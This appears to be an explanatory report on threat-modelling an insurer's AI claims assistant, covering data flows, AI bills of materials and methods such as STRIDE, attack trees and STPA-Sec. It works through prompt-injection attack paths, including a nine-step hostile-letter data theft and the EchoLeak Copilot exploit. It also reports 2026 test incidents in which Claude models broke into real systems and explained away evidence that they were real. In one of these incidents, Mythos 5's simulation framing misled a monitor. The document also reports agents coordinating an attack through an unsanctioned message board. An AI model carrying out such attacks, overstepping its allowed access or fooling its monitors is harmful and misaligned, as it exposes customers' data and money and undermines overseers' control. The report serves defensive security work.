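| Tool server | Customer database | Lookups through a service account | Instructions, authority |
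| Customer database | Tool server | Customer files | Data |
| Tool server | Payment system | Proposed payments through a service account | Data, instructions, authority |
| Tool server | Email gateway | Letters to send in the insurer's name | Data, instructions, authority |
| Orchestrator | Claims handler | Summary and recommendation | Data |
| Payment system | Claims handler | Payments awaiting approval | Data |
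| Claims handler | Payment system | Approval or refusal | Instructions, authority |
| Orchestrator | Log store | Prompts, model outputs, tool requests | Data |
| Tool server | Log store | Tool actions and results | Data |
| Payment system | Log store | Payments and approvals | Data |

The last column records what the insurer intends. A hostile invoice can put instructions on a connection meant only for data.

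Three more routes cross the outer edge of the system: emails from customers, letters to customers, and payments through the bank.

The assessor also needs to check the 70 missing connections, because design documents describe only what engineers planned. Someone may have given the orchestrator direct access to the customer database during testing and never removed it. To look for such connections, the assessor can compare the diagram with firewall rules, account permissions and actual traffic. NIST suggested sorting traffic into four groups: external traffic, and internal traffic from people, from ordinary programs and from AI. An unexpected AI connection would then be easier to spot. ANSSI also advised organisations to keep only the connections that the use case requires, which gives an attacker fewer paths.

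A missing connection can be a design problem. The email gateway has no connection to the claims handler, who sees the assistant's summary and the proposed payment but not the customer's invoice. If the summary is wrong, the handler has little chance of noticing.

The diagram needs at least four trust boundaries. The first lies between the public and the email gateway, because anyone can email the insurer. The second separates the insurer from the vendor that hosts the language model. The third should lie between the orchestrator and the tool server, because the model's requests may reflect something a customer wrote, and the server's tools can access customer files and money. The fourth surrounds the claims handler, who approves proposed payments before they are made.

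The retrieval index holds both the insurer's own policies and letters from customers, so in effect a trust boundary runs through it. The insurer would do better to store the two separately, or at least to label each passage with its origin.

### The bill of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, with their versions and origins. Software companies already use these lists to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems. This voluntary standard adds 50 fields, in seven groups, to the usual fields for software.

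| Group | Fields | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with what tool and format; digital signature; which components include or derive from others |
| System | 9 | Name, version, producer and components; data flows; use of data; inputs and outputs; intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version and producer; known limitations; file hash; architecture; training methods; licence |
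| Datasets | 10 | Name and content; origin; file hash; statistical properties; sensitivity; licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Controls; standards and certificates; security policy information; link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security metrics; operational measures such as uptime |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The insurer can use the hash to check that its copy of the screening model matches the one the maker released.

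The insurer could put its table of connections in the data-flow field, but no field covers how far the system can act on its own. The working group considered adding one and decided against it, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in different ways. System prompts have no separate field either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposed recording them, along with the agent's initial memory and the tool servers it connects to.

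*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a supplement to the AI bill of materials that records what an agent is allowed to do. It covers the agent's tools and permissions, memory, credentials, logs and the actions that need approval. By Dutta and Moharir's count, it covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, while existing AI bills of materials cover 1.5. They chose the 16 themselves, so the score proves little, but the gap is real. A bill of materials could describe the language model perfectly and still omit whether the assistant can send a letter without approval.

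The two main formats for AI bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, are not fully compatible. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) notes that few tools can automatically produce these bills in SPDX 3.0.

### How complete the lists are

Bills of materials for public AI models have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They used a tool from the security project OWASP that scores each list out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54 and the highest was 68.7. Only 39 per cent of the lists named any datasets, 17 per cent gave technical limitations and 10 per cent included a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, about 0.2 per cent, contained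 more than placeholder text.

Even a score of 54 overstates how complete the lists are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as a serial number, that every list had. But the field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 lists. The tool probably missed intended uses that some publishers had stated, so the scores reflect the tool's errors as well as the publishers' omissions. For the insurer, the results matter most if its screening model came from such a site. For the rented language model, the insurer depends on what the vendor discloses.

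Connections are even harder to find in these lists. Wang and colleagues compared *AgentFlow* with three existing tools on 100 open-source agent projects. One tool listed 3,615 items but no connections between them, another found 22 connections, and *AgentFlow* found 1,008. The researchers were testing their own tool, and a high count does not prove accuracy, but a list without connections is not much help in tracing an attack. *AgentFlow* reads only Python programs built with five common frameworks, and it can miss custom connections. The insurer could use a tool like this to draft its table of connections and then check the draft by hand.

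### Common errors

The most tempting error is to assess only the model and call the assistant secure because the model did well in tests. Assessors who do this leave the tool server off the list, and they discover the omission when a false payment goes through and nobody knows which account proposed it or what limit applied.

Teams also leave people out of the component list. They then count "a human approves each payment" as a control that always works, without asking how many payments a handler approves in an hour or what the handler can see. They may learn only after a fraud that the handler's screen never showed the invoice. They also omit suppliers' support staff and engineers who can edit the system prompt.

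Assessors can easily forget outbound routes because they tend to follow an attack inwards, from the email to the database. Stolen data could leave in a letter to a customer, in the text sent to the model's vendor, or in log files that an engineer forwards to a supplier for help. Nobody monitors a route missing from the diagram, so the insurer may first hear of a leak from a customer or a journalist, and by then it may be unable to work out what happened. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Strata, only 28 per cent of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

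## How connections between components create vulnerabilities

At each connection in the claims assistant, the receiving component relies on a condition it cannot check itself. The tool server relies on the orchestrator to send only requests that serve the current claim, and the email gateway relies on receiving only letters that are fit to send. If such a condition fails, the assistant can leak a customer's file even when every component passes its own tests.

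### Why safe components can be unsafe together

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that goes wrong in the handoff between programs. One program approves a payment to a merchant, identified by a short name. A second program looks up the merchant's bank account, substitutes an attacker's account and signs the order. The program that pays finds a valid signature and a permitted type of action, so it sends the money. The approval was correct, but the signature shows only who sent the order, and nothing links the account on the order to the approved merchant.

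Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, call this a security-context discontinuity. It happens when a fact that justifies an action goes missing between components, loses force, changes meaning, is altered without permission or goes out of date. The dropped warning on customer text is one example.

A security control can be written as a contract with four parts, C = (A, G, P, M). A is what the control assumes about its input, G is what it guarantees about its output, P is the set of fields it must pass on unchanged, and M is the set of changes it may make, each with a way to check it. Two controls are safe to join if the guarantees of the earlier one cover the assumptions of the later one, and if every security-relevant field has stayed the same or changed in a permitted way. An assessor can apply this without special software by writing down, for each connection, what the receiver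 assumes and which component guarantees it, and will often find assumptions that no component guarantees.

Zheng and Yang built a prototype that enforces such contracts and ran 2,560 simulated attacks against it, covering 32 types of fault in four settings. None caused harm. The best set-up that lacked some of the checks let 65.6 per cent of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang designed both the attacks and the defence, and they say the results do not estimate real-world probabilities. The experiment is better evidence that a system with several good controls can still have gaps between them.

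Harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens that folder to everyone. Either action alone may be fine. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which the order of the operations, their details and who authorised them determine whether harm results. The claims assistant has good reasons to look up customers' files and send letters, but if it looks up one customer's file and then writes to a different customer, it may leak the first customer's information. Checking each action separately can't detect such a leak. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that tests that send the model a single message and count how often it misbehaves have the same limitation.

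### Data that the model treats as instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. For example, a developer can send a database an SQL command separately from the text a customer entered, so that the database never runs that text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and any retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, which is why indirect prompt injection works. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that developers may never be able to fix the problem fully.

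Developers can label the customer's text as data, train the model to prioritize the system prompt, or screen the text for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still follow an instruction in the customer's text. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword the instruction.

The harm is greater if the model has permissions that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer permissions tricks it into using its own on their behalf. A fraudster who can't query the insurer's customer database can send a letter that gets the assistant to query it. The tool server accepts the request because the assistant's key is valid, and it receives no information showing that the request originated in the letter.

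In ordinary software, developers can fix a confused deputy by passing along the identity of whoever made the request. That is harder with a language model because any text in its input may have shaped the request, so David C calls these models "inherently confusable". A better approach is to lower the model's permissions to those of the person whose text it is reading. While the insurer's assistant reads a customer's letter, it could then open only that customer's file and write only to that customer. It could no longer compare the claim with other people's claims to detect fraud, so a separate program that never reads the letter would have to do that.

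### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through a model only if the model has access to private data, reads text from an untrusted source and has a way to send data out of the system. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had seen attacks exploit it in a dozen products by June 2025.

The language model in the claims assistant reads strangers' emails, receives customers' files and writes letters that leave the company. Removing any one of these three capabilities would stop this kind of theft. The assistant has to read strangers' emails to do its job, but the insurer can give it only the claimant's own file or have someone check the letters.

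Routes out of a system aren't always obvious. If a tool can open web pages, an attacker can have the model put stolen data in the address the tool requests, which the page's owner can see. The trifecta doesn't cover every attack. A fraudster can obtain a false payment without private data, using only untrusted text and a model that can propose payments.

### Model output that another program runs

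Text can also become an instruction after it leaves the model. Suppose the model writes a policy number and the tool server pastes it straight into a database query. A customer who enters part of a database command instead of a policy number may get that command through the model and into the database. Huwyler (2025) notes in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications calls this "Insecure Output Handling".

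Developers can overlook the problem because the text comes from one of their own components. But a model that has read a stranger's letter can repeat what the stranger wrote, so the tool server should treat the model's output as untrusted, just like the letter. The old remedy of sending the command and the policy number to the database separately works well here, because the database will not run the number as a command, whatever the model wrote. The same danger exists wherever a program runs code that a model has written, or a browser displays a model's reply as a web page.

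### Poisoned content that persists and spreads

The email gateway copies customers' emails into the retrieval index, so a hostile email can do harm long after it arrives. Suppose the assistant ignores the email's instructions in March. In May, an honest customer reports similar damage, the orchestrator retrieves a passage from the old email, and this time the model follows the instructions. Deleting the original email would not have prevented this, and an investigator who looked only at the May email would find nothing wrong with it.

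*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists memory, retrieval caches and shared state as places where a compromise can persist. It also warns that a defence may fail after a later component transforms the information. For example, if the assistant summarises a customer's letter containing a hostile instruction and saves the summary as its own note, the instruction may survive without the label "from a customer". When the model next reads the note, the instruction looks like the insurer's own text.

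A compromise can pass between agents in the same way. If the insurer adds a second agent to book repairs and lets it accept requests from the claims assistant, a hostile letter that takes over the assistant can also reach the booking agent through a message that agent is set up to trust. The screening model doesn't check this message because it checks only incoming emails. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on systems with several agents, therefore examines how an attacker's influence crosses from one party to another and what authority it can reach there. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, and the review cautions that failures found in them may not be common in deployed systems.

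Agents can also use connections that nobody planned. The evaluation organisation METR investigated a 2026 incident in which agents from the AI company OpenAI attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

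### Hostile code from a supplier

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. If the insurer downloads its screening model in such a format, a malicious file could take control of the server before the model checks any email. The code would have the same permissions as the program that loaded it and could read keys or change records without having to manipulate any model's output. A malicious software library could do the same.

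ANSSI recommends using secure file formats and checking each model file's integrity before loading it. Comparing hashes can serve as that check, but it won't detect a file that was malicious when its maker published it, or one that an attacker replaced along with the published hash.

Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that the public AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025 and attributed seven of them, about 5 per cent, to the supply chain. Seven incidents are too few to estimate how often suppliers cause harm. The database also contains only incidents that became public, and a company that finds hostile code on its own server may not disclose it. Huwyler's counts are even less useful for prompt injection, because he put it in the same category as deepfakes and disinformation.

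### A hostile letter in the claims assistant

Several of these mechanisms can combine in one attack path. For example, a fraudster with a genuine policy emails a claim letter that contains hidden instructions to include other customers' records in the reply. Because the policy lookup can return any customer's file and nobody approves the assistant's letters before they go out, the assistant could send the fraudster those records.

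| Step | Connection | What happens | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email gateway to orchestrator | Conversion to plain text makes the hidden lines look like the rest of the letter | Flag text that is invisible on the page; label all of it as a customer's |
| 2 | Screening model to orchestrator | The screening model finds nothing wrong | A better screening model, though it will still miss some attacks |
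| 3 | Orchestrator to language model | The letter enters the same stream as the system prompt | Mark the letter as data, which only lowers the chance of success |
| 4 | Language model to orchestrator | The model requests other customers' files | Refuse lookups that do not match the claim |
| 5 | Orchestrator to tool server | The request carries the assistant's key, which covers every customer | Issue a key for each claim that covers only the claimant |
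| 6 | Tool server to customer database | The service account can read every file | Have the database check which claimant the request is for |
| 7 | Customer database to tool server | The files come back | Limit how many files one claim can open |
| 8 | Orchestrator to tool server | The model has put the records in a letter, and the orchestrator asks for it to go out | Search the letter for other customers' names and policy numbers |
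| 9 | Tool server to email gateway | The gateway sends the letter to the fraudster | Hold the letter until a person approves it |

No component breaks its own rules after step 4. The tool server receives a valid key, the database receives a request from an authorised account, and the gateway receives a letter from a program that is allowed to send letters. The claims handler would not notice either, because the handler approves payments and this attack doesn't involve one.

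The controls at steps 5 and 6 are the strongest because they work even if the model follows every word of the hostile letter. Zheng and Yang distinguish between an agent proposing an action, a control allowing it and the action taking effect in the outside world. At step 4 the model has only proposed an action, and the insurer can still refuse it. The log store could give an earlier warning. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so a run of refused lookups may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

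One version of the attack can still work even if each claim has its own key. If the hostile letter is already in the retrieval index, the model may read it while handling an honest customer's claim. The key then opens the honest customer's file, and the letter's hidden instructions could make the model send the reply to the fraudster's address. To prevent this, the insurer must also have the tool server refuse any address that does not belong to the claimant. That check would not have stopped the original attack, because the fraudster was the claimant.

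### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at the security company Aim found a path like this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. They reported the flaw, which they named EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

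The primary disclosure, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions appear to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the mailbox and retrieves the email, which the attacker has written to match many common topics at work.
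3. Copilot follows the instructions, selects sensitive information from the material it has retrieved and puts that information in the web address of an image.
4. A second filter should remove outside links from the answer, but it does not recognise one of the less common ways of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's web page allows images only from approved sites, but these include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites on request. The service passes the address, with the stolen information in it, to the attacker's server.

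The email could also instruct Copilot not to cite it as a source, which made the theft harder to notice. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click anything, though it still requires the employee to ask Copilot something.

Step 4 relied on an ordinary bug in one component, which a thorough test of the link filter might have found. In step 5, Copilot's page trusted Microsoft Teams, and Teams fetched outside content. Each decision was reasonable, but together they gave the attacker a way to send data out. Ravia regards step 3 as the central problem, because an email from outside the company could make the model use data from inside it. The disclosure compares this to a program with few permissions getting a more powerful one to act for it, which is the confused deputy problem again.

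Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. EchoLeak therefore proves that such a path existed in a major product, but not that criminals often use one. Aim's accounts differ on prevention. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have stopped the attack, but Aim Labs' summary page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. An assessor whose company relies on that setting should test it. Both accounts recommend Aim's own product as protection. An academic case study, also titled *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), suggests measures that any developer could adopt, such as keeping outside content separate within the prompt and restricting what the model's output can trigger.

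### The Anthropic test incidents of 2026

EchoLeak needed an attacker, but connections can also cause serious harm without one. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It announced this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its fuller study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

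In all four cases, the models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available.

| Model | What the environment contributed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
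| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details in the exercise opened a route to the internet; a document told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 outside systems installed it; used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica; broke into a real company's system; stopped after recognising the company |
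| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one | Recognised that the website was real but treated it as part of the exercise; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Accidentally made its target unreachable; tried eight times to give up; then entered an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's details |

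The test environment made the incidents possible. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had also run the models without the safeguards against hacking that its released products have. This is normal in such tests, but it is safe only if the network contains the model. In the terms of Zheng and Yang's contracts, the test assumed containment that no component guaranteed. The instructions added to the problem because they did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

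Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Outsiders have drawn similar conclusions. Writing for the digital-rights group EFF, McKinney and Python (2026) said in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that basic precautions would probably have prevented this year's breaches during AI tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the Anthropic cases a problem in the supply chain for evaluations.

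In July Anthropic also thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. By then its researchers had replayed parts of three of the incidents with edited evidence to see what would change the models' behaviour.

When there were signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, the same share as without the signs. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

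Permission affected how Opus 4.7 behaved. It acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, and evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. When a notice on the website forbade access, the figure fell to about 23 per cent, and in most of those cases the model only read information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The research model always gave up soon after losing its target if it had a working command for giving up and was promised no penalty.

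These replays suggest that clear limits and a way to stop would have prevented some of the harm even with the internet connected. They also show that the models contributed to it. Anthropic faulted them for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for pursuing the task recklessly. Differences between models also suggest that the models themselves played a part. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The type of exercise was the same, so it can't explain a gap that large. The absolute figures are less reliable because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that took the exercise for a simulation were right.

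Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the exercise with the duplicated company name. It argues that the exercise reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website's security was so weak that most leading models could have broken in. That is a good argument about the models' capabilities, but it doesn't explain why they went ahead, which is more worrying. Irregular also said that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a short test would probably have missed them.

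Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Still, the September account is more credible than the July one because it rests on experiments rather than the models' descriptions of their own beliefs, and because it is less flattering to the company.

The study also found a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, a system that reviews records of what models have done. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described them as taking place in a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor was supposed to catch the model's mistakes, but its access to the reasoning allowed one of those mistakes to mislead it. If the insurer uses a second model to check the assistant's letters, it should try giving that model the letter and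 the customer's file without the assistant's explanation.

The insurer could also repeat the original mistake during testing. Suppose its engineers test a copy of the claims assistant with invented customers and tell the model that no letters will leave the company. If the copy's tool server still has a working key to the email gateway, and an invented address belongs to a real person, that person will receive a letter about a claim they never made. Before testing, the engineers should try to send a letter out of the test system themselves and confirm that the attempt fails.

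## Methods for finding vulnerabilities between components

Attack paths are easier to follow after an incident than to spot beforehand. Three methods can help an assessor look for them. STRIDE is a checklist of six categories of threat. Attack trees and attack graphs lay out the routes an attacker could take. STPA-Sec starts with the harm the organisation wants to avoid and works back to its causes. The examples here apply each method to the part of the claims assistant that reads a letter and acts on it, from the email gateway to the payment system and the outgoing letters.

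### STRIDE, one connection at a time

Microsoft created STRIDE so that engineers could find security flaws in a design before building it. Analysts often apply its six categories to each component in the data-flow diagram. To find vulnerabilities between components, the assessor can apply them to each connection instead, a variant called STRIDE per interaction:

1. Choose a connection, starting with those that cross a trust boundary, and note the sender, the receiver and what passes between them.
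2. For each of the six categories, ask how such a threat could arise there.
3. Write down the control that would stop each threat, or note that there is none.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow in the diagram with the type of data and the transfer protocol. It adds that requests crossing a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and that the receiver may need to treat the data as untrusted. The table shows the result for two connections in the claims assistant.

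| Category | Email gateway to orchestrator | Orchestrator to tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A fraudster writes from an address that looks like a customer's | Another program uses a stolen copy of the assistant's key |
| Tampering (changing something without permission) | Someone with access to the gateway alters the amount on an invoice | A malicious software library changes the bank account in a payment request |
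| Repudiation (denying an action later) | A customer denies sending a claim, and the gateway has not kept the original email | The log shows the assistant's key but not the letter that led to the request |
| Information disclosure | Text from one customer's attachment ends up in another customer's claim | A request opens the file of someone unrelated to the claim |
| Denial of service | One enormous PDF holds up every other claim | The model repeats a lookup until the tool server stops responding |
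| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have) | Hidden lines in a letter act as instructions to the model | A request prompted by a letter uses the assistant's access to every file |

An assessor who relies on STRIDE's charts could easily miss the hidden lines in the customer's letter. The charts give suggested categories to check for each kind of interaction, and for an outsider sending input to a program, these are spoofing and repudiation. An analyst who followed them would ask whether the letter really came from the customer, but not whether the model could treat its text as instructions. For connections that feed a language model, it is safer to ask about all six categories. With 20 connections that makes 120 questions, although many take only a few seconds.

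Experiments have not shown that analysing a system connection by connection finds more threats than analysing it component by component. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, had 27 teams of master's students analyse a home-monitoring system. On average, the teams that worked by component found 62 per cent of the threats, and those that worked by connection found 49 per cent. About 60 per cent of the threats reported by each group were correct. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students. They measured how fast the teams found correct threats and how many of the reported threats were correct. The connection teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

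The system in these experiments had no language model, and the researchers counted threats of every kind, including many that involve only one component. The results are a good reason to check the components as well, but they provide little evidence about threats that arise only between components, such as the lost warning on customer text.

An assessor using STRIDE by connection still examines only two components at a time. They can find that a passage from the retrieval index might contain hostile instructions and, separately, that the tool server might propose a false payment, but they have to notice for themselves that the passage could cause the payment.

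*ASTRIDE* (2025) extends the STRIDE checklist with a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) instead uses a layered framework called MAESTRO, arguing that STRIDE cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. The extra category is a useful reminder to check for agent-specific attacks, but tracing a threat from one component to the next requires a map of the routes it could take.

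### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Where the branches are joined by "or", any one of them is enough. Where they are joined by "and", the attacker needs them all. For a fraudster who wants the insurer to pay a false claim, a small tree looks like this:

- A false proposal reaches the payment system, because the model follows hidden instructions in
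  - (a) a new letter, or
  - (b) an old letter stored in the retrieval index;
- **and** a claims handler approves the proposal, because
  - (c) the assistant's summary is misleading, or
  - (d) the handler is too busy to check.

Any of four combinations is enough for the fraud to succeed: a with c, a with d, b with c, or b with d. Fault trees, an older method from safety engineering, apply the same logic to accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that engineers use them to identify "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that lead to the failure.

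The "and" means the fraudster has to get past both the model and the handler, but one letter can do both. The text that makes the model propose a payment can also make it write a reassuring summary, and the handler never sees the invoice. Before counting two branches as two barriers, the assessor should check whether they share a cause. Recording shared causes also helps the assessor estimate likelihoods later. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that estimates should account for the dependencies in the scenario.

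The assessor can turn each serious entry in the STRIDE table into the goal of a tree. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides ready-made trees organised this way, though they predate language models with tools.

An attack tree becomes unwieldy when attackers have several entry points and several goals, but an attack graph can show them together. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) represents a system as blocks joined by the flows through which an attack could enter or spread. It then assigns probabilities to those routes, but the diagram is useful even without them.

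In the graph below, a hostile letter can do harm by reaching the payment system or the outgoing mail. The orchestrator appears twice because it first prepares the model's input and later carries out the model's requests. The graph omits the customer database to keep the example small.

| No. | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email gateway | Orchestrator, preparing input |
| 2 | Email gateway | Retrieval index |
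| 3 | Retrieval index | Orchestrator, preparing input |
| 4 | Orchestrator, preparing input | Language model |
| 5 | Language model | Orchestrator, carrying out requests |
| 6 | Orchestrator, carrying out requests | Tool server |
| 7 | Tool server | Payment system |
| 8 | Tool server | Email gateway, outgoing mail |

The graph has four paths:

- New letter to false payment: 1, 4, 5, 6, 7
- New letter to harmful reply: 1, 4, 5, 6, 8
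- Stored letter to false payment: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7
- Stored letter to harmful reply: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8

Connections 4, 5 and 6 lie on all four paths, so removing any one of them blocks every path. The assistant can't work without 4 or 5, but it can still summarise letters without 6. Removing 6 may therefore be the right choice if the insurer can't make the rest safe.

If the insurer needs all three, it has to remove at least two other connections. Only three pairs block every path: 1 and 2; 1 and 3; and 7 and 8. Removing connection 1 would stop the assistant from reading new claims, so the practical choice is 7 and 8, the payments and the letters. The insurer can keep both if each has a check that a hostile request cannot pass.

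The payments already have such a check, since a claims handler approves them. But the handler relies on the assistant's summary, which adds a route from the orchestrator through the handler to the payment system. The check on connection 7 is sound only if the handler can also see the original documents. Attackers can also fool AI-based controls, as Camacho and colleagues point out, so the full graph should show the screening model as a component that might fail.

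Listing paths by hand becomes unreliable in larger systems. A standard minimum-cut algorithm can find the smallest set of connections whose removal blocks every path, and the assessor can mark connections that must stay so that the algorithm doesn't choose them. No algorithm can make up for a connection missing from the graph. The method also finds only harm that starts with an attacker.

### STPA-Sec

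System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering for finding commands that could lead to harm, including in systems where every part works. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during landing. The vibration produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the craft crashes.

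Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed applying the same approach to security, and the resulting method is called STPA-Sec. It pays less attention to who might attack and more to how the system could get into a state that an attacker can exploit. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the basic procedure, which looks like this for the claims assistant:

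1. **List the losses**, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here they are money paid without good reason, private information in the wrong hands, and an honest customer left unpaid.
2. **List the hazards**, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "The insurer pays more than a claim justifies" is a hazard. "The tool server crashes" is only a possible cause of one. The handbook suggests at most seven to ten hazards. Reversing each one gives a constraint, such as "the insurer must pay no more than a claim justifies".
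3. **Draw the control structure**, which shows who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The claims handler controls the payment system by approving or refusing payments. The information available to the handler is the assistant's summary and the list of payments awaiting approval.
4. **Find the unsafe control actions** by asking when each command, or its absence, could lead to a hazard.
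5. **Write causal scenarios** that explain how each unsafe action could come about, by accident or on purpose.

The table applies the fourth step to the command "approve payment".

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The handler leaves a valid claim unapproved, and the customer cannot pay the garage |
| What if someone gives it when they should not? | The handler approves more than the claim justifies |
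| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The handler approves a payment before reading a letter that withdraws the claim |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | Approval for weekly car-hire payments continues after the repair is finished |

One causal scenario for the second row involves no attacker. On Monday a garage sends an invoice for €900. The model summarises it correctly, the tool server proposes the payment and a handler approves it. On Tuesday the garage notices a mistake and sends a new invoice for €600, without saying that it replaces the first. The model summarises it correctly too. A different handler checks the payments awaiting approval, where Monday's payment no longer appears, and approves the €600, so the insurer pays €1,500 in total for a €600 repair.

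No component failed, and nobody gave false information. The payment system shows handlers pending payments but not completed ones, and it shows the model neither. A check for duplicate payments might not help, because the amounts differ. Applying STRIDE to each connection would probably miss the problem, since every message is genuine and reaches the right place. The attack graph has no starting point for this case because the garage is honest.

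The assessor then asks whether someone could cause the same harm on purpose. For example, a dishonest customer could send two versions of an invoice on different days. Showing the handler every payment already made for the same damage guards against both the mistake and the fraud.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, the user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. It can read the calendar, change events and send emails, all of which it needs for this task.

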